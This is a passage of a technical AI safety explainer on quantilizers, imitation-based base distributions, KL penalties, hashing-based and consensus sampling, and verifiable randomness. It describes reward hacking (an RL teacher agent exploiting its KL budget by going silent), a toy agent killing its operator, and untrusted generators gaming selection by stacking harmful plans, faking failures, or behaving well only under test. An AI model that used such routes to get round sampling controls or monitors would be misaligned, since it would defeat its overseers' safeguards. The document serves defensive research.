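Every limit so far is a multiple of some quantity measured under the base distribution γ. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a harmful plan at most ten times as often as γ does. If γ produces one harmful plan in a million draws, the quantilizer picks one at most once in 100,000, but if γ produces one in ten, the limit is 100% and rules nothing out. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and leaves the question open.

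The base distribution γ should produce good-enough plans often as well as harmful ones rarely, since a γ that always does nothing also has a low rate of harm. Let h be the probability that a draw from γ is harmful, and g the probability that it is good enough for the job. A quantilizer is sure to return a good-enough plan only if *q* is at most g, so the lowest limit it can then guarantee on the probability of harm is h/g. With h at one in a million and g at one in ten, the limit is one in 100,000. If g is also one in a million, the limit is 100%.

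Designers cannot make up for a low g by adding a few clever plans from elsewhere, because a strategy that may pick plans absent from γ has no lower bound on its performance, as Carey notes.

The table lists five candidates for γ.

| Base distribution | Why harm might be rare | How to sample it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over plans | Harmful plans are a small share of the list | Pick an entry at random | The odds depend on how someone wrote the list, and most entries may be useless |
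| Weighted towards short descriptions | No particular reason | Write a program by tossing coins | "Get the highest score" is a short description |
| Recorded human actions | People rarely do such things | Draw a record | Few records, and none for new situations |
| Learned imitator of people | As above, where the imitation is accurate | Run the model | Little variety in familiar situations, too much in unfamiliar ones |
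| Pretrained language model | Most text describes ordinary behavior | Prompt the model | The text also describes liars, villains and rogue machines |

### Uniform sampling and the way plans are written

Suppose a plan is a steady rate for filling a 100-cubic-meter tank, from 1 to 100 cubic meters an hour. An old pipe bursts at rates above 50, but the specification omits this limit. If the designers describe each plan by its flow rate and sample uniformly, about half of the sampled plans are harmful. They could equally well describe the same plans by filling time, from 1 to 100 hours, and sample that uniformly. Then only about 1% of the sampled plans are harmful, because the pipe bursts only when the tank fills in under two hours.

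Describing the plans by flow rate or by filling time is equally correct, but the choice affects which plans are selected. If faster filling scores higher, a 0.1-quantilizer over flow rates draws from rates between about 90 and 100, and the pipe always bursts. A 0.1-quantilizer over filling times draws from times between 1 and about 11 hours, and the pipe bursts about 10% of the time.

Lists of separate plans have the same problem. If one of ten plans is harmful, a uniform draw picks it 10% of the time. Suppose a new file format records the minute at which a pump shuts down, and only the harmful plan shuts one down. That plan now takes up 60 of the 69 entries, and the probability of harm rises to 87%. Designers could group near-identical plans and give each group equal weight, but first they have to decide which differences matter.

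A reader of *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to quantilizers, worried that a very capable system could invent thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action, much as children who earn points for trying new foods argue about which small changes make a food new. Another reader replied that a quantilizer is supposed to draw from a model of what trusted people do, so the number of variations makes no difference, because together they get only as much probability as people give to actions of that kind.

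Uniform sampling also makes g tiny for most practical tasks. For example, a humanoid robot that sends random signals to its motors will almost never make coffee.

### Short descriptions

Weighting plans by the length of their descriptions partly solves the encoding problem. Each program of length ℓ bits gets probability 2^(−ℓ), and tossing a coin for each bit samples from this distribution, provided no valid program is the beginning of another. If the designers switch to another programming language, the probability of any plan changes by at most a constant factor, 2ᶜ, where c is the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A 50-bit translator still allows a change by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

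A short description does not make a plan harmless. This γ even favors the behavior the designers want to avoid, because an instruction to find and carry out the highest-scoring plan can be very short, even when that plan is long and strange.

### Recorded human actions

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. For example, making some other fatal disease more common could lower cancer rates, and a flawed score might rank this action first. But people would hardly ever do it, so the base distribution γ gives it very little weight.

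Using records of human behavior as the base distribution also keeps g high. Suppose people use a joystick to make the robot brew coffee and succeed half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer that scores their attempts by whether the coffee gets made picks only from the best quarter, so it always succeeds.

The rate of harm in a set of records is only an estimate of the rate among people. If one of 100 records contains a freak action, that action gets a probability of 1%, even if people take it only once in a million times, and a 0.01-quantilizer will pick it every time if it scores highest. Records also can't supply a base distribution for a situation that has never come up.

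Records can also leave out why an action was safe. An engineer may skip maintenance only after inspecting the transformer and finding it in good condition. If the records list the schedules but not the inspections, a system that samples from them will skip maintenance as often as the engineer did, but sometimes when the transformer is in poor condition.

### Imitators that are too accurate, or not accurate enough

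A model trained on human records can produce actions for situations that the records do not cover. But an extremely accurate model may put nearly all its probability on one action. If that probability is 99.9%, a 0.1-quantilizer picks anything else at most 1% of the time, so the score has almost no influence. A less accurate model spreads its probability more widely, but much of that spread comes from the model's errors, and the designers did not intend the quantilizer to select among those.

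People may often miss good plans because they never thought of them, not because they considered and rejected them. Designers could therefore predict what a person would do in varied circumstances, for instance if the options were shuffled or the person had just thought of a random word, and collect the predicted actions. This seems harmless in most cases, but pretending that the room is warmer would worsen a decision about whether to wear a jacket. Designers could also predict the action of a randomly chosen member of a large profession, since members' choices vary more than one person's do.

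Another option is to drop the model of people and make plans with smaller measured side effects more likely. The protection then depends on whether the measure captures the hidden harm, which was also the difficulty with the specification.

An imitator may also be unable to do what people can. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. If it learns to fill in grids by imitating people, its grids will usually be wrong. A quantilizer that samples from these grids will rarely solve the puzzle unless *q* is very small. Looser limits let the system find solutions, but give little guarantee that it will find them as a human would.

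### Why imitation leaves room for new behavior

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell found a deeper problem with imitators in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the person from the imitator small, and a KL penalty on the agent makes the divergence of the agent from the imitator small. Keeping both small does not limit the divergence of the agent from the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the imitator and the agent each press it one time in a thousand. The person's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

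The main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about how the person behaves and weights each by its initial plausibility and its fit to the records. Cohen and colleagues use an idealized version called Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more initial weight. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any hypothesis H that predicts the person well, and any event E that has never happened. H′ is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions as H until E happens, and from then on predicts that the person will pursue the agent's score almost perfectly.
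2. H′ needs only a little more code than H. If the extra code is Δ bits long, H′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of H.
3. E has never happened, so H and H′ fit the records equally well, and no amount of past data changes their relative weight.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its weight to the prediction that the person starts maximizing. An agent can follow that prediction from then on, at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits.

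Apart from a change of units, the cost is at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, U is the agent's score, v is the expected score it aims for (any value below the best possible), and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search. The formula doesn't depend on how the person behaves, so the result holds even if the person would never do anything of the kind.

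The amount of training data does not appear either. More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

If Δ were 20, the imitator would give this sort of policy a probability of at least one in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole policies could then pick one about once in 10,000 times, even though the real person never would. An agent with a KL budget of 20 bits could pick one every time.

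In an ordinary programming language, the extra code would probably take hundreds or thousands of bits, so a 20-bit limit on KL divergence looks safe. However, developers often penalize KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word), which allows a much larger total over a long output. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that produces 100,000 tokens can reach 1,000 nats, or about 1,400 bits. The argument also assumes that near-perfect scores are dangerous and that the agent is clever enough to work out how to get them. Solomonoff induction cannot be run on any computer, so the theorem is more a warning about increasingly careful imitators than about any existing one.

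Limiting total variation distance, which measures differences in probability instead of ratios, is worse than limiting KL divergence. Under such a limit, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even if γ is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was that score. Mixtral was also the base distribution, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

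With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned the neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used nearly all its budget trying and partly succeeded.

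A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student's remarks. They guess that the agent stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from the people the imitator had learned to copy. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained model's teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

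The evidence is modest. There were three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers dropped one of the four because its agent had learned too little. The agent became a rude teacher, which is not a catastrophic outcome. The experiment shows that a small budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behavior that people would rarely show. It does not test whether high-scoring policies are simple in general, which the theorem requires.

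A reader of the *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* discussion on the forum LessWrong suggested that such behavior would look odd in a high-level summary even if each token looked normal, so checking summaries might catch it, but said this would need testing. A commenter on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* similarly wrote that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to limit long-term plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating.

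### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps only the hypotheses with substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses remain for a choice among actions A, B and C. The first assigns them 90%, 10% and 0%, the second 80%, 15% and 5%, and the third 70%, 30% and 0%. The imitator then gives A 70%, B 10% and C 0%, and asks a human the remaining 20% of the time.

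If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, and the cut-off for dropping hypotheses is low enough, that description stays in the set forever with high probability. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent that stays within an amplification factor or KL budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the person, and it cannot do anything the person never does.

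The probability that this imitator asks for help falls to zero over time, since the sum of the cubes of that probability over all steps is finite. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator, even approximately, at the scale of a language model. Training several models and taking the minimum might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behavior limits how far the system can surpass people.

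### Pretrained language models

A language model is the easiest γ to sample. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests training one on human text, telling it that it is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and asking it to describe how it would do so. The model might write as someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person raises g but also h. For instance, a gifted biologist might invent something valuable that also makes engineered pandemics easier.

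Selecting harder makes this worse, because a very high-scoring answer might come from an imaginary biologist more brilliant than any living one, or from an imaginary AI system posing as a biologist. A reply to Jermyn argues that the statistical trade-off between power and safety matters less than the training text, which was never safe. A reader of *Explained Simply* similarly complains that models learn from a lot of fiction, which skews what they learn about how people behave on certain topics.

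Commercial chat models have also gone through reinforcement learning, so they no longer just predict human text. Another reader of *Explained Simply* recommends using the base model from before that stage. Retraining a model on its own best outputs, to raise its standard of ordinary work, causes the same problem. The prospect of gradual change did not reassure Jermyn, since a continuous path could lead from an average person to a dangerous system. Each round of retraining also produces a new γ that nobody has audited.

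A machine that copied human behavior perfectly might still be unsafe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that people deceive others to advance their own interests. A system with ordinary human flaws could run many copies of itself and share information among them quickly. Human actions have a low rate of harm partly because each person has limited reach. Bengio and colleagues would rather train a system to explain human behavior than to imitate it, and use it to estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm.

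### When most successful plans are harmful

A γ under which harm is extremely rare can still fail if harmless success is rarer. In a 2024 post indexed on GreaterWrong, Thomas Kwa illustrates this with a toy model called the murderous shortcut. An agent must build a tower by placing N bricks in N steps while a human operator is present. At each step, an agent following γ places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly one with probability 1/4, kills the operator and places a normal brick with probability p = 10⁻²⁰, and otherwise does nothing. The agent draws from γ until a run succeeds, which amounts to a quantilizer with *q* equal to the probability of success.

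If wobbly bricks are acceptable, the killing gives no lasting advantage, and it remains unlikely until the tower has about 3 × 10¹⁹ bricks. In the other version, the clumsy operator knocks the tower over whenever the agent has placed a wobbly brick. Without the killing, every brick must be normal, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ. Once the operator is dead, both kinds of brick work, so each later step is twice as likely to succeed. The odds that a successful run includes a killing are approximately

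4p × 2ᴺ

The killing becomes more likely than not at 65 bricks and more than 99.9% likely at 75. For a 1,000-brick tower, p would have to be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The quantilizer's limit holds throughout, but it is too loose to rule anything out. Over 75 steps, a run drawn from γ kills the operator with a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁸ and succeeds with a probability of only about 1 in 10⁴². Dividing the first probability by the second gives a limit far above 1, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway. Drawing at random among the successful runs cannot help, because the operator is killed in nearly all of them.

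A more skilled γ helps much more than a smaller p. Suppose γ places a normal brick 49% of the time and a wobbly one 1% of the time, with p unchanged. The killing then makes each later step only about 2% more likely to succeed. The odds that a successful run includes a killing are about 4 in 10¹⁸ at 75 bricks and become even only at about 2,050 bricks. Making p a hundred times smaller with the original γ delays even odds by only about seven bricks.

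Kwa finds the model more interesting than directly worrying, because it leaves out human oversight and the way real systems choose plans. The model's steps are also independent, whereas a skilled builder plans ahead. But extra copies of an agent or control over more servers would give the agent more options at every later step, much as the operator's death does in the model. If the specification does not rule out such a move, the move's advantage grows with the length of the task.

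## Who supplies the candidate plans

Every limit so far depends on how often the base distribution γ produces harmful plans. In practice, γ may be whatever list the generator submits. If m of the N verified plans on that list are harmful, a uniform draw is harmful with probability m/N, and the generator controls both m and N.

In the running example, a uniform draw from all 5,000 verified plans is harmful 0.1% of the time. If the generator submits only 20 plans, including the five harmful ones, this rises to 25%. If it submits only those five, harm is certain. The verifier accepts all of these plans because each has a valid certificate. The draw is still fair, but it can only select from the plans submitted.

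Even a generator that isn't malicious will submit too many harmful plans if its developers trained it to find high-scoring plans and harmful plans score well because they skip a precaution. A selection rule that uses the scores then increases the risk. A 0.1-quantilizer over the 20 submitted plans picks one of the top two, so harm is certain if both are harmful. The worst case over the whole verified set was 1%. For a rule that accepts the first good-enough plan, the order of the list also matters. Auditing past lists would expose a careless generator, but not one that submits harmless lists whenever it detects a test.

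### Near-duplicates

A generator can easily meet a minimum list length by adding near-identical plans. Suppose it makes 990 versions of one harmful plan by shifting its start time a minute at a time, then adds ten different harmless plans. A uniform draw from these 1,000 plans picks a harmful one 99% of the time. Grouping the near-identical plans, as suggested earlier, and drawing uniformly among the groups lowers the rate to one in 11, or about 9%.

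Grouping requires a cut-off for how similar two plans must be, and a generator can make its versions differ just enough to miss it. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, studies weights that need no cut-off, for lists that an adversary may have written. The closer two entries are, the more of their weight they share, and a small change to an entry changes the weights only slightly. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the method to any measure of distance. One use is to discount near-identical posts from coordinated social media accounts without deciding which accounts are fake.

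Such weights depend on the measure of distance. A generator could write 100 plans that differ in every measured respect but all skip the same precaution, and designers can't group plans by a harm they don't know about. Reweighting also can't add the thousands of harmless plans that the generator left out. If the list has five distinct harmful plans and ten harmless ones, equal weights still give a one in three chance of harm.

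### Keeping a random share of the plans

The designers can instead control the distribution and use the generator only to find plans. Rejection sampling does this when verified plans are common enough. If only one plan in a trillion passes, they need a solver, a program that searches for plans that satisfy the specification. But a solver returns whichever plan its search reaches first, and an untrustworthy solver may deliberately return a harmful plan.

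Complexity theorists found a way around this in the 1980s by making the solver choose from a small random share of the plans. Each plan is written as a string of bits. A coin toss for each position determines whether its bit is included in a sum, and one more toss determines whether the sum must be even or odd. Any given plan meets this parity constraint with probability 1/2. Ten such constraints keep about one plan in 1,000, and the solver has to return a verified plan that meets all ten, which anyone can check.

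Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random constraints of this kind in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986) to eliminate solutions of a logic problem until there was a fair chance that exactly one remained. Their aim was to show that problems with at most one solution are, in general, no easier than problems with many. In 2024, the forum post *How to safely use an optimizer* applied the idea to powerful, untrusted optimizers.

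If 5,000 plans are verified, five of them are harmful, and the share kept is one in 1,000, five plans survive on average. Each harmful plan survives with probability 0.1%, so the probability that at least one does is at most 0.5%. If no harmful plan survives, the solver cannot return one, however hard it searches.

All the plans might drop out, leaving nothing to return. For any two plans, whether one survives the constraints is independent of whether the other does, a property that University of Waterloo's *Lecture 14* defines as pairwise independence. The variance of the number of survivors is therefore the sum of the individual plans' variances, which is about 5. Since the average number of survivors is also about 5, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability of having none is at most about 5/5², or 20%. If the plans' survival were fully independent, the probability would be only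 about 0.7%.

The limit on harm is five times the 0.1% rate of a true uniform draw because it covers the worst case, in which the solver always returns a harmful plan if one survives. In general, this factor is at most the average number of surviving plans. The table shows the trade-off for different shares.

| Share kept | Average number of survivors | Chance that a harmful plan survives, at most | Chance that no plan survives, at most |
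|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 1 in 250 | 20 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 in 50 | 100 | 10% | 1% |

Designers can also use the scores by asking the solver for the best plan in its share. With five survivors on average, this resembles best-of-5 and has the same limit on harm.

Trivial variations of a plan must not count as separate plans under the constraints. If the file format has a comment field that the verifier ignores, the solver could try different comments on one harmful plan until some version met all ten constraints, which would take about 1,000 attempts. Designers can prevent this by applying the constraints only to the bits that determine what the plan does. They should leave out the proof too, because one plan can have many proofs.

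The solver also must not know the constraints in advance, or choose them, which makes the source of the random bits important.

### Proving that no plan is missing

If the solver reports that nothing survived, the designers need a proof that the share was empty before they toss new coins and try again. Otherwise, an untrustworthy solver could keep reporting failure until a harmful plan survives. Each attempt gives it up to a 0.5% chance, so over 100 attempts it could succeed about 39% of the time. Keeping a larger share after each failure would increase the risk further.

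The designers also need similar proofs to choose the share, because they must know roughly how many verified plans exist. Programs called approximate model counters estimate this number by adding parity constraints until few enough solutions remain to list. If three solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 3 × 2¹⁰, or about 3,000. The programs repeat this several times and take the median. A solver that hides some of the remaining solutions lowers the estimate, which would lead the designers to keep too large a share.

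Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a counter that does not require trust in the solver, described in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*. They proved once, in a proof assistant, that the method gives an accurate count with high probability. On each run, a verified checker confirms each solver result that rules out further solutions. Given the same time and memory as the counter, the checker fully certified 84.7% of the counts that came with certificates. The accuracy guarantee still depends on a trusted source of random bits.

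The project also uncovered errors in software that people already used. The solver had a bug that its usual random testing could not find, and the counter's random bits were slightly biased. No developer or user had reported either problem.

### From a random share to a uniform draw

Designers can use complete lists to reduce the 0.5% to the 0.1% of a true uniform draw. Ten parity sums divide the verified plans into 1,024 cells, one for each combination of even and odd, with about five plans in each. The system picks a cell at random, the solver lists every plan in it, and the system draws one from the list, so the solver has no influence over which plan is selected.

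This is not quite uniform, because a plan that is alone in its cell is more likely to be chosen than one that shares its cell with nine others. *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) corrects this with empty slots. Suppose no cell holds more than 20 plans. After listing a cell, the system draws a slot number from 1 to 20 and starts again if that slot is empty. Every plan then has the same chance per attempt, 1 in 20,480. About a quarter of attempts succeed, and 0.1% of those return a harmful plan. Repeating the attempt is harmless here, because failure depends on the slot number and not on the solver.

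Valiant, Vazirani and Jerrum (1986) had earlier shown, in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, that a program can draw a plan uniformly at random if it can count the plans. If 3,000 of the 5,000 plans start with a 0, the program sets the first bit to 0 with probability 60%, then counts the plans that match that choice to set the second bit, and so on. If the counts are approximate, the draw is almost uniform.

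Chip designers test circuits on random inputs that obey a set of constraints, and they want every allowed input to have the same chance of being chosen. In *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014) report that Bellare and colleagues' method was too slow for problems with more than a few tens of variables, while their own program, UniGen, handled up to 486,193. UniGen estimates the number of solutions, tries a few cell sizes, and returns a random member of a cell that has neither too many solutions nor too few. Much of its speed comes from applying the parity constraints only to variables that determine all the others. In the largest problem, 31 variables were enough, and a draw took about 13 minutes on average.

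UniGen guarantees that no solution is more than about 1 + ε times as likely as under a uniform draw, where the user sets ε to any value above 1.71. Chakraborty and colleagues set ε to 6, which gives an amplification factor of 7 and a limit of 0.7% in the running example. The actual distribution was far closer to uniform than the guarantee requires. Four million draws on a problem with 16,384 solutions were hardly distinguishable from those of a perfectly uniform sampler.

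As the last section described, the odds in a uniform draw depend on how someone chose to write the plans down. To follow a different γ, designers can apply the constraints to the random bits that γ uses to generate plans. If a program turns 100 coin tosses into a plan, the solver has to find a sequence of tosses that meets the constraints and produces a verified plan. A plan that γ produces twice as often has twice as many sequences that produce it, and so twice as many chances to meet the constraints. The solver must be able to reason through the program, which is realistic for small programs but hardly for a large language model. In a related approach, *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning*, by Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, combines parity constraints with a solver to draw short programs that fit given data, favoring the more probable ones, and tests the method on 22 learning problems.

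### Testing whether a sampler is uniform

Many samplers in practical use have no such guarantee. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025), Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues ran five statistical tests on seven samplers, and only UniGen3, a later version of UniGen, passed all five. SPUR failed four, although it has a proof of uniformity and an earlier test had used it as a trusted reference. A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the program that implements it. One test counted repeated solutions in a setting where a uniform sampler should average about ten repeats. UniGen3 averaged 10.2 and CMSGen about 77,000.

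CMSGen's developers had adjusted its settings until its output passed a testing program called Barbarik. CMSGen failed all five of the new tests, so passing one test is weak evidence that a sampler works well if its developers tuned it to that test.

*On Testing of Samplers* (2020) describes Barbarik's successor, which looks for a pair of solutions that the sampler treats unequally. It builds a similar problem in which only those two solutions remain and draws from it many times. A uniform sampler should return each about half the time, so a large imbalance is evidence of bias that people can inspect. This takes far fewer draws than measuring the whole distribution, but it needs a trusted sampler for comparison. In *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call verifying a sampler "a notoriously hard problem". Their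 method was up to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones, but they implemented it only for programs that sample from standard distributions such as the Poisson.

Tests like these can detect broad bias, but a sampler could cause hidden harm by favouring only a few particular plans. The most direct test counts how often each solution appears and requires at least five draws per solution, or 25,000 draws for 5,000 plans. Many real problems have more than 2⁶⁴ solutions, far too many to count this way. If the solver has proved that its list of the solutions in a cell is complete, and the random bits are sound, designers can rely on the draw without testing the sampler's statistics.

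### Agreement among several generators

Hashing requires a specification that a solver can search, and a long plan in ordinary language rarely has one. Consensus sampling, described earlier as a defense against harm that nobody can recognize, relies on several generators instead. If two generators independently propose the same plan, people have some reason to trust it even if one is malicious, because the other proposed it too. Long plans almost never match exactly, so the method compares the probabilities the generators assign to the same plan.

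In each of up to R rounds, the system draws a plan and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the k generators give it, divided by the average of all k. Suppose two of three generators are safe and s is 2. The third proposes a certain harmful plan half the time, while the safe ones each propose it one time in a million. The system draws this plan with probability about one in six. The average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million, so the system accepts the plan, once drawn, with probability about six in a million. The chance that it draws and accepts the plan is therefore one in a million per round, the same as for a safe generator. If the third generator proposed the plan more often, the system would draw it more often but accept it less often, and this chance would stay the same.

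This is why the probability of harm over R rounds stays within the limit given earlier, R times the average for the safest s generators. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an unsafe generator can do no more than pick one of R plans drawn from the safe ones, or force the system to abstain. The solver in the hashing method is similarly limited to picking from the few plans that survive. With R = 44, the choice among 44 plans and abstention gives an unsafe generator about 5.5 bits of influence.

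The limit assumes that each generator samples from the probabilities it reports. If the third generator could report zero for the harmful plan, the acceptance probability would rise from six in a million to 75%. The designers therefore have to run the models themselves instead of asking an outside service for plans and probabilities.

They can also include the verifier by treating a plan that fails verification as a rejected draw. The limit on harm still holds, but the system abstains more often because only agreement on verified plans counts.

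### When the generators disagree

How often the system abstains depends on the overlap between the safe generators. The overlap of two generators is the sum, over all plans, of the smaller of their two probabilities for each plan. It is 1 for identical generators and 0 for generators that never propose the same plan. With three generators, two of them safe, the system abstains with probability at most (1 − overlap/2)ᴿ.

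With an overlap of 0.2, the limit on the abstention rate is 0.9ᴿ, which falls below 1% at R = 44 rounds. If the safe generators cause harm one time in a million, the probability of harm is then at most 44 in a million. With an overlap of one in a million, the system might need about nine million rounds to get the abstention rate down to 1%. The limit on harm would then exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule with a tighter worst-case limit on harm must abstain more often.

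In the main experiment on consensus sampling, two of the three sources were ordinary runs of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third produced images that looked normal but encoded a made-up credit card number. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 23%, 10% and 0% with two, three and four rounds.

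With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the unsafe source assigned zero probability to every image but its own. In that case, the formula gives abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which roughly match the observed rates. The experiment confirms that the procedure works as designed, but not how often independently trained models would agree.

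Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase the overlap. Short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula, leave less room to differ than long text. A small trusted model could also write every plan, while larger models supply short hints or reject bad drafts. Designers could also loosen the acceptance rule, for instance by making each plan up to eight times as likely to be accepted. This reduces abstention much faster than it increases computation, but it also raises the limit on harm eightfold.

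Consensus sampling also requires the generators to fail separately. With three generators, two of them safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of them for it to work. Jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, are harder to stop because some of them work on many models.

The generators can also all share ordinary mistakes. If they all learned from engineers who don't know that the old pipe in the earlier example bursts at high flow rates, they will all propose such rates, and the consensus sampler will readily accept them.

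## Who supplies the randomness

The parity constraints and final draws of the last section need random values that nobody has chosen. Computers usually make random-looking numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines everything that follows, so whoever picks the seed also picks the plan. Suppose an operator wants a result that a single draw gives with probability 1%. The operator can try 100 seeds in private, keep one that gives the result and claim to have drawn once. This amounts to best-of-100 selection with a private score, and it succeeds 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the time.

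Among 5,000 equally likely plans, finding a seed for one particular plan takes about 5,000 attempts. Lim and Yong (2026) timed a similar search in *Seal, Then Sample*. They study proofs that a provider ran a language model correctly. A random sample determines which parts of the computation the provider has to prove. If the sample depends only on data that the provider supplies, the provider can fake one part and keep altering the fake until the sample misses it. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop with a small model, so 5,000 attempts at that speed would take about a minute. Like openly repeated draws, k private tries can multiply a quantilizer's amplification factor by k.

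A draw can also be biased without any cheating, as when a language model makes it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini models remained strongly biased even when they could write and run code to pick random numbers. When the models were told to use the current time as the seed, Gemini 3 Pro was the most reliable, but older models did not always follow the instruction, and several draws at the same moment would still favor the same numbers. Seeding from the clock also lets whoever starts the program choose the plan by choosing when to start it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to make a model's draws match stated probabilities, but warns against using it for security because someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the seeds.

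### Fixing the list before the draw

The basic rule is to fix the candidate plans, their weights and the sampling program before drawing the random value. Someone who already knows the value can change which plan is selected by reordering the list, adjusting a weight or making the program count from the bottom.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, uses a procedure like this to choose its nominating committee by lot. It publishes the pool of volunteers and announces which public random values it will use before those values exist. Anyone can then repeat the selection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same idea to lists that their owners want to keep private, such as hidden test questions for AI systems.

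The owner of a private list can publish a commitment to it, which is a short fingerprint computed by a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two lists with the same fingerprint, so when the owner later reveals the list, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the list hasn't changed. Karamuk and colleagues hash each item separately, so the owner can reveal the drawn items without revealing the rest. They hash each item together with a secret random value called a salt, which prevents outsiders from identifying an item by hashing guesses.

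### Commit-and-reveal

People who don't trust each other can also use commitments to make a random number together. To get a number from 0 to 15, each person secretly picks one in that range and publishes a salted hash of it. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their number, and the result is the remainder after dividing the sum by 16. If even one person picked at random and kept the number secret, the result is uniformly random, because the others had to commit before they could see it.

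The last person to reveal has an advantage, because they know the result before anyone else. If they dislike it, they can claim that their connection failed. If the group then starts again, they get a second draw, which raises their chance of getting a 1% result to about 2%. If the group instead adds up whatever numbers it has, several people who cooperate and reveal last can choose which of their numbers to withhold. Seven such people have 2⁷ = 128 combinations to choose from, which raises their chance of getting a 1% result to about 72%. Fines for withholding help only if they exceed what the cheats stand to gain.

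*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a variant for checking language models that run on many people's computers. Each computer publishes a fingerprint of its intermediate results, and a hash of all the fingerprints becomes the seed for choosing what to check. This works if no computer sees the others' fingerprints before publishing its own. If they appear one at a time, the last computer can try many slightly different versions of its data before publishing, which is the search that Lim and Yong measured.

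### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function replaces the group with a single provider. The provider creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one. Given an input, such as the fingerprint of a list of plans, the provider uses the secret key to compute a random-looking output and a short proof. Anyone can use the proof and the public key to check that the output is correct for that input, without learning the secret key. The provider can't try several seeds, because each input has only one valid output.

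Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, point out that publishing the public key fixes all future outputs. A provider who colludes with the generator can compute the draw for thousands of slightly different lists and tell the generator which one to submit. Even if the provider is honest, someone who can influence the input and see the outputs in advance can choose the input with the most favorable output.

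Designers can use an agreed serial number for each decision as the input, so the generator cannot vary it. But the provider then knows every draw from the start and could pass that information to whoever writes the lists.

### Public beacons

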